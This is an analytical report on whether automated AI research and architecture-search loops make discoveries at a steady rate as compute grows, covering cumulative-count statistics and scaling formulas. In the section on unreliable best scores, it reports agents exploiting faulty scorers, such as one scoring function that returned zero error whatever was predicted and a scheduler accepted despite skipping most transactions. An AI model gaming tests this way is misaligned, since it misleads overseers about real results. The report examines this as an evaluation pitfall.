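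Language models have shown this pattern strongly when generating research ideas. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), a model generated 4,000 short ideas on each topic, and software marked an idea as a duplicate if its text was very similar to any earlier one. All but 200 of the 4,000 were duplicates. The share of new ideas fell from batch to batch, and the total number of distinct ideas levelled off. Newer models may repeat themselves less, but *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) found that their ideas cover a substantially narrower range than those of human researchers.

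When some kinds are much more common than others, the number of distinct kinds found often follows Heaps' law, a power law with an exponent below 1. The name comes from linguistics, where the number of different words in a text grows more slowly than its length. Tria, Loreto and colleagues (2013), in *The dynamics of correlated novelties*, found the same kind of growth in Wikipedia edits, online tags, the words in texts and people's choice of music.

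An urn of coloured balls can model how novelties appear. At each step, someone draws a ball at random and returns it with ρ extra copies, which makes that colour more likely to be drawn again. If the colour has never been drawn before, they also add ν + 1 balls in entirely new colours. The number of distinct colours drawn grows as a power law with exponent ν/ρ when ρ is larger than ν, and linearly when ν is larger than ρ. In a discovery loop, ρ would represent the pull towards reworking successful designs, and ν the new possibilities that each original design opens up. Linear growth in distinct designs is therefore possible in principle, if each original design opens up enough new possibilities. But these results describe very long sequences, and *Universalities in the Avalanche Dynamics of Novelties and Non-Novelties* (2025) uses a separate expression for the early part.

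Of ASI-Arch's 105 discoveries, 42 have names that begin with "Adaptive" or "FusionGate", which suggests a good deal of repetition. A language model made up the names, so they are only a rough guide to how the designs work.

A better measure would compare the designs themselves. *Tracking scientific discovery of avian phylogenetic diversity over 250 years* compares the actual order in which bird species were discovered with random orders made by shuffling the discovery dates. Early naturalists found species that were more distinct from one another than expected by chance, while recent discoveries are less distinct. The same method would work on a list of architectures, given a measure of how much two designs differ.

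ASI-Arch's novelty check should reduce repetition, but it also keeps repeated ideas off the horizontal axis, because the software rejects them before training and doesn't count them as experiments. If the proposer model needed two attempts per experiment at the start and ten at the end, discoveries per experiment could stay constant while proposals per discovery rose fivefold. Training probably takes much more compute than writing a proposal, so the extra proposals might hardly affect total compute, but they would still be an early sign that ideas were running out.

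### When learning and exhaustion cancel

The hit rate can also stay nearly constant when the search does change, if two effects offset each other. The count grows faster as the search learns from earlier finds to make better proposals, but this is offset by the shrinking number of undiscovered designs.

A model of species discovery combines the two. In *The patterns of vascular plant discoveries in China*, the expected number of new species in a period is

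(a + b·S) · (M − S)

where S is the number of species already found and M is the total that exist. The first factor grows as botanists build on earlier finds, and the second shrinks as they run out of species.

With invented constants for a search like ASI-Arch (M = 210 and a = 105b), the formula gives a misleadingly straight line. The discovery rate rises by 12.5% over the first half of the run, then falls back to its original value by the 105th discovery, when the run ends. The count stays within one discovery of a straight line throughout, but by the end the search has found half of the available designs. A second run of the same length would add 70 discoveries, and a third only 25.

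Species records also show how hard it is to anticipate a slowdown in discovery. *How Many Species Are There on Earth and in the Ocean?* fitted curves to the discovery of higher groups, from genera to phyla, since 1758. It reports that there was often no obvious point at which discovery began to slow.

Xu, Mi and colleagues' figures on the sources of ASI-Arch's ideas imply a hit rate of about 6.9% for designs based on the system's own experience, 5.6% for those based on the human library and 3.9% for those based on neither. If the differences are real, moving entirely from the library to experience would raise the hit rate by about a quarter. That increase could hide a modest decline caused by good designs becoming harder to find.

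### A line produced by the retesting rule

A steady pace of retesting can also produce a straight line if the pass rate stays constant. A batch of m candidates yields m·s·q discoveries if researchers retest a share s of them and a share q of those pass.

On the revised figures, ASI-Arch retrained about four designs for every 50 trials, and about 70% of them passed, which gives about three discoveries per batch of 50. If the group simply took the four most promising designs from each batch, the search could improve a great deal without yielding more than four discoveries per batch. It could also get much worse and still supply enough designs to retest. If 1,350 candidates really passed the first stage, each batch had about 38 to choose from, and that number could fall by almost nine-tenths before the group had fewer than four to retest.

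The pass rate q would probably drop as the available designs got worse, so running out of good designs would still affect the line somewhat. Xu and colleagues may also have chosen designs to retest in some other way, such as by a fixed score, and the number retested would then change with quality. A table of how many designs they retested from each batch would settle this.

### Why cumulative plots fit so well

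Researchers often cite R², the share of the variation in the data that a straight line accounts for, as evidence that a trend is linear. It is a poor guide here because a straight line accounts for much of the variation in any rising curve. The table gives R² for five hypothetical searches with the same number of trials as ASI-Arch, without random noise.

| Change in hit rate over the run | Finds in the first half | R² of a straight line | Average trial number of the finds |
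|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles steadily | 42% | 0.993 | 985 |
| Stays constant | 50% | 1.000 | 887 |
| Falls steadily to half | 58% | 0.993 | 788 |
| Falls as a power law, b = 0.5 | 71% | 0.960 | 591 |
| Falls steadily to zero | 75% | 0.938 | 591 |

Even a search that has stopped finding anything by the end gets an R² of 0.94. Chance alone would lower the R² of a constant-rate search to about 0.993 on average, the same value as for a search whose hit rate halves or doubles. So R² cannot be used to distinguish these three searches in a run of this size. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) warns more generally that a high R² does not mean the model is correct or will generalize.

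Each point on a cumulative plot also includes all the earlier finds, so the points aren't independent evidence, and one lucky batch raises every later point. Economists call a related problem spurious regression. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) fits one running total of random numbers to another, unrelated one and gets an R² that looks good. The problem shows in the residuals, the gaps between the data and the line, which keep the same sign for long stretches.

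Epidemiologists have measured how much this matters. In *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015) simulated epidemics with a known rate of spread and fitted a standard model to the weekly and the cumulative case counts. With cumulative counts, the 99% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 25% of the time. The estimates were fairly accurate on average, but the intervals were much too narrow. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* found the same pattern in published work on that epidemic, where the typical interval was about 85% narrower in models that used cumulative counts.

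Some researchers regard the smoothness as an advantage. *Temporal patterns and geographic heterogeneity of Zika virus (ZIKV) outbreaks* used cumulative cases partly because they smooth out reporting delays and corrections, and got a slightly better fit with them. That is reasonable for comparing countries by a single method, but it doesn't help in testing whether a rate has changed, because the smoothing hides the changes.

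### Testing the finds in each batch

King and colleagues recommend fitting models to the raw counts for each period, never to running totals. For a discovery loop, that means counting the finds in each batch. With a constant hit rate of 5.9%, batches of 50 would average three finds with a standard deviation of 1.7. A single batch is too noisy to interpret, so the test has to look for a trend across all batches.

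One way is to fit a power law to the rate itself. *Unbinned contigs expand known diversity in the global microbiome* models the rate at which additional samples yield new microbial species as k·N^(−γ), where N is the number of samples. If γ is 0, the rate is constant. If γ is between 0 and 1, the total grows as a power law with exponent b = 1 − γ. If γ is 1 or more, the study treats discovery as saturated.

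Another method allows the slope to change at particular points. *Temporal trends in the discovery of human viruses* used it to find increases in the rate of discovery around 1930 and 1954. In ASI-Arch, the natural place to look for a change is trial 200, when the cold start ends.

The simplest test needs only the trial number of each discovery. If the hit rate were constant, the average trial number of the 105 discoveries should be about 887, with a standard error of about 50. A much lower average would mean that discovery had slowed. If the hit rate fell steadily to half its initial value, the average would be 788, two standard errors lower, and a standard 5% test would detect the decline about half the time. If the rate fell steadily to zero, the average would be 591, and the test would almost always detect the decline.

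Xu and colleagues' line is straight enough to rule out a search that had nearly run out of designs, which would have made about three-quarters of its discoveries in the first half and produced an easily visible bend. If the hit rate stayed roughly steady over 1,773 trials while the novelty check was rejecting repeated ideas, the proposer model was probably not recycling a small stock of successful designs. In a simple model without learning, where each discovery removes one design from a fixed pool, a pool of 210 would have halved the hit rate by the end. A smaller decline would imply a larger pool, so the search may well have started with several hundred successful designs available to find.

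## Do other AI systems make discoveries at a steady rate?

If automated discovery in general grows linearly with effort, other systems should show the same pattern as ASI-Arch. Several research groups have counted what their systems found, but they count very different things. Of the groups discussed here, only the company Edison Scientific reports linear growth, and its evidence comes from scientists' judgements at three points in a run. In the most detailed record, from a ten-week study in Dublin, the discovery rate fell and then partly recovered after people changed the setup.

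### A line through three points

Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) describe Kosmos, a discovery loop that analyses scientific data. A scientist supplies a dataset and a research objective, and Kosmos then works in cycles for up to 12 hours. In each cycle, AI agents carry out up to ten tasks, such as searching the literature or writing and running analysis code. Kosmos stores summaries of the results and uses them to choose the next tasks. In an average run, the agents carry out about 200 tasks, read about 1,500 papers and run about 42,000 lines of code. Unlike ASI-Arch, Kosmos doesn't score its findings numerically, so people have to decide which ones matter.

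Academic groups working with the company reviewed the output after cycles 5, 10 and 20. They answered a questionnaire about how many findings in the report they considered "valuable or significant", and how long their lab would have needed to produce similar findings without AI. Mitchener and colleagues write in the abstract that the number of valuable findings "scales linearly" with cycles, but in the results section they write only that it scales with cycles, and they give no slope or fitted curve.

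Three data points are too few to establish that growth is linear. Suppose a group counted ten valuable findings after 20 cycles. Linear growth from zero would give 2.5 findings after five cycles and 5 after ten, while a power law with an exponent of 0.8 would give 3.3 and 5.7. The two curves differ by less than one finding at each point, and scientists' counts of valuable findings could easily differ by more than that.

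Estimates of research time suggest slower growth. Seven groups estimated that the findings from a 20-cycle run would have taken them 6.14 months on average, with a standard deviation of 2.49. The estimate roughly doubled from cycle 5 to cycle 20, while the number of cycles quadrupled, which corresponds to a power law with an exponent of 0.5.

A straight line also fits if it starts at about two months instead of zero and rises by 0.2 months per cycle. At cycle 10, this line predicts 4.1 months and the power law predicts 4.3. That difference is small compared with the standard error of the seven-group average at cycle 20, which is about 0.9 months. The two curves would be easy to tell apart after 100 cycles, when the line predicts about 22 months and the power law about 14.

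The count and the time estimates are hard to reconcile at face value. If the number of findings quadrupled while the research time only doubled, the average finding in the later report would represent half as much human work. Later findings may reuse the reading and data preparation behind earlier ones, or may be smaller.

Mitchener and colleagues also estimate research time from the work Kosmos does, allowing 15 minutes per paper and two hours per data analysis, which gives 4.1 months per run. This estimate measures effort and would grow almost linearly with cycles even if Kosmos found nothing, so it isn't evidence of steady discovery.

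Everyone who evaluated the output coauthored the paper, and several of them supplied the datasets. They know the subjects well but are not independent. The report format may also affect the count. An average report has three or four discovery narratives with about 25 claims each, so if the format stays the same, the number of findings per report must eventually level off.

The paper describes one run that went well beyond 20 cycles, a 35-cycle study of Alzheimer's disease. The team compared Kosmos's reports from cycles 8 and 35, found the earlier one more cohesive, and based the titles and summaries of the final report on it. Cohesion doesn't measure the number of findings, but this is a reason to be cautious about assuming the linear trend continues past 20 cycles.

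### What checking does to a count

Scientists also checked 102 statements from three Kosmos reports by repeating the analysis or searching the literature, and found 81 (79.4%) accurate. Accuracy was 85.5% for statements based on data analysis, 82.1% for those from the literature and 57.9% for interpretations that combined the two. The last figure probably represents 11 of 19 statements, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 36% and 77%.

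Errors change the shape of a discovery curve only if the error rate changes during the run. If a fifth of the findings are wrong at every stage, removing them lowers the slope by a fifth and leaves the line straight. But accuracy might decline, perhaps because later findings depend more on interpretation, and then correct findings would grow more slowly than reported ones. In an extreme case, if accuracy fell from 85.5% at cycle 5 to 57.9% at cycle 20, a fourfold increase in reported findings would be only a 2.7-fold increase in correct ones, an exponent of about 0.7. The published accuracy figures don't compare early and late cycles, so they don't show whether accuracy declined.

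Findings may also be less accurate than individual statements. If a finding depends on three statements, each with an independent 79.4% chance of being right, all three will be right only about half the time. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones.

Retesting reduced the number of discoveries much more in a second search by the group that built ASI-Arch. Xu, Mi and colleagues used their more general system, ASI-Evolve, to look for better reinforcement learning algorithms, which train a language model by rewarding good answers. In 300 rounds, the system found 10 algorithms that beat a standard method called GRPO on a model with 4 billion parameters. On a 14-billion-parameter model, only three of them showed statistically significant improvements in every area tested. The search therefore produced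 one discovery per 30 rounds before retesting and one per 100 after it.

These are totals for the whole search. Even with exact dates, we could learn little about its rate from ten finds. If the hit rate fell steadily to half its starting value, the average find would come at round 133 instead of round 150, a shift well within the standard error of about 27 rounds.

The architecture results for ASI-Evolve come from the ASI-Arch search itself, so they can't be counted as a second case of steady discovery.

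### Large totals and easy tests

The largest count of new architectures comes from Genesys, a system from the Allen Institute for AI and Dartmouth College. *Language Modeling by Language Models* (Cheng, Clark and Richardson, 2025) reports 1,162 new designs, of which 1,062 were "fully verified". A language model proposes a change to an existing design, and a second model reviews it. Other models write the code in small pieces, and the software checks that the new design runs and trains properly.

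"Verified" here means that the system trained and evaluated a design, whether or not it beat a baseline. The 91% success rate therefore measures how often Genesys produced a design that could go through training, not how often those designs were improvements. That rate is still an achievement. Cheng and colleagues found that writing the code piece by piece raised the share of successful designs by about 86 percentage points compared with asking a model for the whole program at once.

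The number of verified designs also depends on the training budget. Genesys tests designs at sizes from 14 million to 350 million parameters, and it can train fewer at each larger size. A plot of verified designs at a given size would mostly reflect how quickly the researchers chose to use that budget. Their best designs beat comparable GPT-2 and Mamba2 models on six of nine benchmarks, and they report that the fitness of new designs improved over time. Both results measure quality, so they would not establish a steady rate of successes.

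### Counting at equal compute

*Discovered, Not Designed* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a better comparison because its two search methods had the same total GPU compute. The Meta team started with a 185-million-parameter language model. GPT-5.5 proposed changes to its architecture, its optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and other parts of training.

The first method, direct evolution, ran five searches that trained every candidate on the full dataset of 97 billion tokens. The second, Population Evolution, ran five searches on 2% or 5% of the data and shared results among them. It retested promising candidates on the other small datasets, then on two datasets of about 10%, and fully trained only those that passed. This saved enough compute for 100 proposals per search, compared with 14 for direct evolution.

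The final test was average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, where the unmodified model scored 40.25%. A candidate succeeded if it improved on that by at least 1% in relative terms, or about 0.4 percentage points. Population Evolution produced 13 successes from 39 full training attempts, with a best gain of 2.48%. Direct evolution produced none from 70, with a best gain of 0.92%. The team also counted successes at other bars:

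| Required relative gain | Population Evolution, 39 attempts | Direct evolution, 70 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 21 | 6 |
| 1% | 13 | 0 |
| 1.5% | 8 | 0 |
| 2% | 3 | 0 |

Population Evolution leads at every threshold, but the apparent size of its lead depends heavily on the threshold chosen. At 0.5%, it has 3.5 times as many successes as direct evolution. At 1%, direct evolution has no successes, although its best candidate missed the threshold by only about 0.03 percentage points.

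Both methods also depend on one training run of the unmodified model. If that run had by chance scored 0.2 points lower, the 1% threshold would have given roughly the counts now in the 0.5% row; if it had scored 0.2 points higher, roughly those in the 1.5% row. The count of 13 could therefore easily have been 21 or 8 with the same candidates.

The team repeated the comparison with a model that handles images as well as text, this time requiring a 4% reduction in loss. Population Evolution succeeded in 57 of 61 attempts, and direct evolution in 12 of 100. The other four Population Evolution attempts produced no score, so every candidate with a score passed. When the threshold is this easy to meet, the number of successes tracks the number of candidates tested, so it can't be used to tell whether the search is getting better or worse.

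A fixed passing score also allows small refinements to count as new discoveries. The best text-only design scored 41.25% and the design it modified scored 41.13%, both above the 40.65% needed to pass. The 13 successful designs fall into just three groups: changes to the optimizer's updates, changes to how the model represents word positions, and averaging the model's parameters over the last part of training.

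Peng and colleagues report totals from one complete run of each method and don't fit a curve of successes against compute. They say only that each run took thousands of GPU-hours, so readers can't calculate a rate. One success came from the hundredth and last proposal of its search, which is weak evidence that the search had not exhausted its possibilities. The runs are better evidence about the effect of method, because the same compute produced 13 successes or none depending on how the team tested candidates. A figure for discoveries per GPU-hour therefore reflects the testing procedure as much as the compute.

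### When ideas arrived over ten weeks

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) provides the timing data that the other studies lack. The researchers, at University College Dublin, gave a single language-model agent an unusual image-recognition architecture to improve. Over about ten weeks, the agent submitted around 150 training jobs and used about 2,400 GPU-hours. It tried one idea at a time and kept a change only if the measured accuracy beat that of the current best design, so each success raised the accuracy that the next change had to beat.

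| Stage | Ideas tried | Ideas kept |
|---|---|---|
| Basic architecture, CIFAR-10 images | 6 | 4 |
| Training settings and layout, CIFAR-10 | 7 | 5 |
| Long plateau, CIFAR-10 | 29 | 6 |
| After access to research literature, CIFAR-10 | 21 | about 8 |
| Larger model, CIFAR-100 images | 32 | about 10 |
| ImageNet, a much larger image collection | 18 | 2 |

The agent kept nine of its first 13 ideas but only six of the next 29. A split this uneven would occur by chance less than one time in 200, although Safdar and Saadeldin drew the boundaries between stages after the run. They plot the share of the last ten ideas that succeeded instead of a running total, and they fit no curve to the number of successes.

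After the plateau, the researchers let the agent search the literature and encouraged it to change the code. Code changes then rose from 5% of its ideas to 76%, and the share of ideas it kept rose from 21% during the plateau to 38%. An increase that large in the share kept would happen by chance about one time in seven. The researchers also changed several things at once, so literature access may not have caused the increase.

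Averages over longer periods hide this variation. The agent kept 36% of its ideas in the first phase, which covers the first three rows of the table, then 38% and 32% in the next two. The running totals at the end of each phase were 15 successes after 42 ideas, 23 after 63 and about 33 after 95, which form almost a straight line when plotted. That line depends on people introducing new tools, a larger model and a different dataset. The rate then fell to one idea in nine on ImageNet.

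Despite the early slowdown, the agent built on its successes. Its first 42 results set 15 new records, compared with about three expected if they had been independent draws from the same distribution as the starting design. But each idea modified the current best design, so even a simple program that made random changes and kept the improvements would probably have set more records than independent draws would. The result therefore doesn't show that the agent's analysis of its successes was useful.

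Some of the later successes may also have been luck. Ideas kept during the plateau improved accuracy by only 0.17 percentage points on average. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so a score near 95% has a sampling error of about 0.2 points. Testing every design on the same images reduces that error, but variation between training runs adds to it. The agent never proposed repeating experiments with different random seeds, although its instructions suggested this. If luck accounts for some of the six successes, the real slowdown was steeper.

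The successes also varied widely in value. The first idea the agent kept, adding a standard layer that the starting design lacked, raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by 21.41 points. This was 79.5% of the total gain on that dataset, leaving about 5.5 points for the other 22 or so successes. A typical run took 2.5 hours, but the longest ImageNet runs took days, so the final slowdown would look even sharper if plotted against GPU-hours instead of ideas.

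### The same search with a fixed bar

Under a counting rule like ASI-Arch's, which compares each idea with the original baseline, discoveries in the first phase of the Dublin experiment would have grown almost linearly. The starting design scored 69.67% on CIFAR-10, and the first successful idea raised this to about 91%. After that, almost any idea that trained properly would have beaten the starting design, including most of those the agent rejected for falling slightly short of the current best. The total would have been close to 42 discoveries from 42 ideas, rather than the 15, most of them early, that beat the current best.

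The Dublin slowdown therefore doesn't contradict ASI-Arch's near-linear count, because the two searches used different standards for what counted as a discovery. Easy standards also explain the high pass rates in Genesys and in Meta's image-and-text search, where nearly every working candidate could pass. Kosmos is harder to classify, because its judges decided for themselves what was valuable and may have expected more from later reports.

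None of these studies independently confirms that discoveries grow linearly with compute. That would require a long run with a fixed, demanding threshold for success, no human changes, and a date for each success. Meta's text-only search comes closest. Peng and colleagues could add much of the missing evidence by publishing when each of the 13 successes occurred and how much compute the search had used by then. Even then, 13 successes would be too few to reveal anything but a large change in the rate.

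## How does the best result improve with more compute?

In almost every automated search that researchers have tracked closely, the best result improves quickly at first and then more and more slowly. How soon it levels off depends on the agents, the test and how the compute is divided. Researchers at Meta have described this most explicitly, by fitting a formula that relates the best score to the number of AI agents and the hours they work.

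### A formula for agents and hours

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin et al., 2026) describes a discovery loop for machine-learning competitions. A central program keeps a population of candidate solutions, picks one or sometimes two of the better ones as parents, and gives them to an idle agent. The agent, a language model with its own GPU, reads the parent code, tries changes, fixes errors and adds a new candidate to the population. Up to eight agents work at once, without waiting for each other.

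The test, MLE-bench-30, consists of 30 past competitions from the website Kaggle. The score is the percentile rank a solution would have earned among the human entries, from 0 for last place to 100 for first. With eight agents and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as the proposer model, the average was 71.7% after three hours, 81.5% after 24 and 83.1% after 72. Going from three hours to 24 added 9.8 points, or about 3.3 per doubling of time, while going from 24 to 72 added 1.6, or about one per doubling. Because the gain per doubling shrank, the score grew more slowly than the logarithm of time.

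The formula gives the average percentile rank P for N agents after t hours:

P(N, t) = 100 · g/(g + 1), where g = α · log(γt + 1) · log(βN + 1)

The inner quantity g is α times the product of two logarithms, one for agents and one for hours. Both logarithms start at zero, so g is zero with no agents or no time. The constant γ sets how soon extra hours bring diminishing returns, and β does the same for extra agents. The score is g/(g + 1) on a scale from 0 to 100, so it is 50 when g is 1, 75 when g is 3, and 90 only when g reaches 9.

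Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted the constants to runs of one, two, four and eight agents using the older Gemini 3.0 Pro, and got α = 0.973, γ = 2.631 and β = 4.854. These values match the published scores if the logarithms are base 10. For eight agents and 24 hours, γt + 1 is 64.1, with a logarithm of 1.81, and βN + 1 is 39.8, with a logarithm of 1.60. Multiplying the two by α gives g = 2.81, so P is 100 · 2.81/3.81, or 73.8%. The observed score was 71.8%. The same calculation for the other published scores gives this comparison:

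| Agents | 3 hours: formula, observed | 24 hours: formula, observed | 72 hours: formula, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.5, 41.3 | 57.4, 56.8 | 63.0, 63.5 |
| 4 | 54.7, 56.9 | 69.7, 71.2 | 74.4, 76.5 |
| 8 | 59.6, 59.9 | 73.8, 71.8 | 78.0, 76.0 |

The formula fits closely, with an R² of 0.98, but it predicts that going from four agents to eight adds about four points at both 24 and 72 hours. In the runs, the change was a gain of 0.6 points at 24 hours and a loss of 0.5 at 72. The standard errors are about 3.5 points, so the extra agents may have helped somewhat, but the data hardly support the curve beyond four agents.

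### A ceiling chosen in advance

The Meta researchers built saturation into the formula before fitting it. They required the score to be zero with no agents or no time, to approach 100 as either grows without limit, and to gain less from extra agents once the agents have worked for a long time. These requirements are reasonable for a percentile rank, which cannot exceed 100. But every curve this formula can produce flattens towards 100, so a good fit is not evidence that the search saturates there. Testing for saturation would require comparing this formula with others, such as one whose ceiling can vary.

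The results for individual competitions suggest a lower ceiling. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, 20 of the 30 competition averages were above 95% after 24 hours. Six were below 40%, and none of these changed by more than two points over the next 48 hours. The remaining four competitions produced about two-thirds of the total gain. If the six low averages never improved and the other 24 reached 100%, the overall average would be about 85%. Some of the six may still improve, since one of the three runs on a smartphone-positioning task reached 100%, while the other two stayed near 5%.

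The average curve is smooth partly because it mixes finished tasks, stuck tasks and a few that are still improving. The curve could flatten at a different level for another set of 30 competitions. The size of the improvement also depends on the measure. Between 24 and 72 hours, the average rank rose by only 1.6 points, but the share of runs good enough for a gold medal rose from 41.1% to 52.2%.

If the formula held at larger scales, high scores would require very large amounts of compute. With the Gemini 3.0 constants and the best division between agents and hours, an average score of 75% would take about 250 GPU-hours, 80% about 870, 85% about 5,200 and 90% about 95,000. Only the 75% estimate falls within the range of the experiments, whose largest runs used 576 GPU-hours.

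### Predicting a newer model

Hambardzumyan and colleagues also tested whether the formula carries over to another language model. They kept β from Gemini 3.0 Pro, assuming it reflects how the agents share work and not which model they use. They refitted α and γ to Gemini 3.1 Pro runs with one or two agents, then predicted the runs with eight, with a typical error of 3.6 points. Their reported R² of 0.92 is less informative because it also includes the runs used in the fit.

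With the new constants, α = 2.673 and γ = 0.481, the predicted scores for eight agents are about 62% at three hours, 82% at 24 hours and 87% at 72 hours. The observed scores were 71.7%, 81.5% and 83.1%. The prediction is close at 24 hours, but about 10 points too low at three hours and about 4 points too high at 72 hours. It implies a gain of 4.5 points over the last 48 hours, almost three times the actual gain of 1.6 points.

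This tested extrapolation from few agents to many. The researchers did not run the equivalent test for time, which would fit the formula to the early hours of a run and predict the later ones. Forecasters would need that test more. Only one of the three constants transferred. The other two changed by factors of 2.7 and 5.5, which suggests that they are specific to a particular model.

### When the best score is wrong

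More search can also make solutions do worse on the final test while the best recorded score keeps rising. Earlier teams found this after long runs of their agents and blamed overfitting to the data that guided the search. Hambardzumyan and colleagues reproduced the problem by letting agents choose their own validation data and report their own scores. The average percentile rank fell from 56.8% after 24 hours to 56.3% after 72 hours.

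They then fixed the data split for the whole run, hid the answers from the agents and used a separate program for scoring. With these changes, the average rose from 71.8% to 76.0% over the same period. To check for overfitting, they chose the final solution once by its score on the data that had guided the search and once by its score on data the search had never used. The results differed little, whereas the first method should have done clearly worse if the search had been memorising its validation data.

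They conclude that noisy evaluation had been mistaken for overfitting. Some solutions had looked good because of a lucky data split or a faulty score, and the search then built on them. The evidence against memorisation is strong for runs of this length. It is less clear how much each part of the new procedure contributed, since fixed data, hidden answers and independent scoring were all introduced together.

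In one example, an agent worked on a competition to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. It stored the correct outcomes as words but set the scoring function to read them as numbers, so the function returned an error of exactly zero whatever the model predicted. A search that relied on this score would keep the solution as its best for the rest of the run.

Repeated search can find faults in the test itself. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, ran three evolutionary search methods on five optimisation tasks, with 40 independent runs of 200 proposals for each pairing of method and task. In one task, a program must order a set of database transactions so that they finish as early as possible. Runs of AdaEvolve, one of the search methods, averaged 4,766, but the best of 40 scored 21,277. The winning program scheduled only one transaction from each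 set of 100, and the scorer accepted it.

A single false success adds only one to the discovery count, but it can leave the best-so-far score at a meaningless value for the rest of the search. Scores used to pick the best candidate therefore need stricter checks than scores used only to decide whether a candidate passes.

### Why agents stop improving

Some plateaus come from the agent rather than the task. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) took the code of five highly rated conference papers from 2025 and removed each paper's new method. An agent had to invent its own method and beat the remaining baselines. The main agent used GPT-5 and had three runs per task, each with 12 hours and $10 of model usage.

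The agent beat the strongest baseline in one of the 15 runs. In that run, which involved explaining time-series predictions, it also beat the original paper's method. Across the tasks, most of the improvement came early, and performance levelled off after about nine hours. Garikaparthi and colleagues attribute the plateau to the growing history the agent had to track. Late in a run, the agent spent much of its time retrying failed steps, debugging and repeating similar experiments. Giving the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10 did not improve the results.

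Running out of ideas may have contributed. In more than 20 runs on a task about learning new categories without forgetting old ones, every method followed the same basic recipe under a different name. But agents given a short description of the missing method usually still failed to beat the baselines, which suggests that carrying out ideas was harder than coming up with them. The nine-hour limit is not general, because it comes from short runs of a 2025 model working mostly alone, and Meta's groups of agents were still improving after 24 hours.

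Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation about history directly in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*. They let agents write programs for a coding contest until progress stalled, then continued each search in two ways. In one, the agents kept their full history. In the other, fresh agents started with only the best program. Each agent then made 30 more proposals.

| Setup | Gain with full history | Gain after a restart |
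|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.6% | 4.5% |
| Four separate agents | 1.9% | 7.0% |
| Four agents that share programs | 1.4% | 9.2% |

The restarted searches also cost only about half to three-fifths as much, because their prompts were shorter. Each setup had just three repeats and the gains varied a lot, so the order of the three restart figures is uncertain. But the agents' behaviour supports the explanation. Before the sharing team's first restart, its typical edit shrank from about 150 lines to 30, and its reasoning per proposal fell by three-quarters.

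Restarting delayed the slowdown but did not prevent it. In the main experiment on the same contest, the average best score rose by 11.2% in the round after the first restart, 4.8% after the second and 1.7% after the third. Tan and colleagues expect this slowdown on tasks where scores have an upper limit.

ASI-Arch writes a new prompt for every proposal and includes only a few earlier designs, so a long history is less likely to limit it. Its best score could still flatten for other reasons, but the nine-hour plateau in ResearchGym is only weak evidence that it would.

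### Longer runs or more of them

A search can spend its compute on depth, by refining the same line of work for longer, or on width, by trying more candidates or agents in parallel. In the AIRA2 formula, the best division has a simple solution. If N agents work for t hours, the budget is C = N·t, so the product of βN and γt is fixed at βγC. The product of the two logarithms is then largest when βN and γt are equal, which gives

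N = √(γC/β)

When the budget doubles, the best split therefore uses about 1.4 times as many agents, each running for about 1.4 times as long. For 192 GPU-hours, the best split is about ten agents for 19 hours with the Gemini 3.0 constants and about four agents for 48 hours with the Gemini 3.1 constants, so a better model changes the recommendation considerably. Near the optimum, the exact choice matters little. With the Gemini 3.0 constants, the formula predicts that ten agents would score only 0.1 points more than eight, but seven points more than a single agent working for 192 hours.

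The agents also have to share what they find. When Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran eight agents without access to any earlier solutions, the average reached 64.0% after 24 hours and only 65.2% after 72. One agent that built on its own earlier solutions reached 63.5% after 72 hours with an eighth of the compute. The full system reached 76.0%. The number of discoveries can grow linearly with compute even when a search doesn't learn from earlier attempts, but here the best score from such a search fell well behind.

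More agents do not always help, even if they share results. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, found that a single large team scored lower with 100 agents than with 64 on all four tasks where they tried this. On the SPIKE-SARS2 task in *AutoScientists* (2026), the two smallest groups of agents beat the default group of nine. The AIRA2 formula cannot describe such a decline, because its score always rises with N.

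When Wang and colleagues divided 100 agents into ten teams, the best team beat the best of 100 separate agents on 10 of 12 tasks. The average advantage was 27%, but it falls to about 12% if one task, writing formal mathematical proofs, is excluded. Adding more separate agents brought diminishing returns, with 20 achieving 60% to 94% of the improvement that about 100 achieved. Longer sessions helped even less. On a task about classifying points in a network, doubling the session from six hours to 12 raised an agent's average score from 52.0 to 52.7.

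When a search works in rounds, the best number of proposals per round tends to grow with the total number of proposals. *Test-Time Scaling for Scientific Equation Discovery* tested searches that made between 1 and 128 proposals to find an equation that fits a dataset. On biology problems, two proposals per round worked best for totals of four to 16. For a total of 128, the best plan was four rounds of 32 on biology problems and two rounds of 64 on materials problems. On the biology problems, making 128 proposals one at a time reached an accuracy of 0.965 and took more than two hours, while four rounds of 32 reached 0.984 in 26 minutes.

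The study does not call this a universal law. It tested only eight budgets, several widths performed almost equally well, and accuracy was close to its maximum at the largest budgets. Even with the best width at each budget, more compute brought diminishing gains.

Xing, He and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs*, did fit a formula to this trade-off. They express the best score V as a fraction of the best published result, so 1 − V is the remaining gap:

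log(1 − V) = k + a·log T + b·log N + c·log T·log N

T is the number of rounds (depth), N is the number of candidates per round (width), and k, a, b and c are fitted constants. With one candidate per round, log N is zero and the gap shrinks as a power of T, much like the loss in a neural scaling law. The last term captures how depth and width affect each other. The table uses the constants fitted for Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to calculate the gap left after 64 proposals.

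| Task | 64 rounds of 1 | 8 rounds of 8 | 1 round of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles into a square | 8% | 9% | 12% |
| Spacing 16 points evenly | 23% | 12% | 17% |
| Placing 11 points so that the smallest triangle they form is large | 40% | 57% | 90% |

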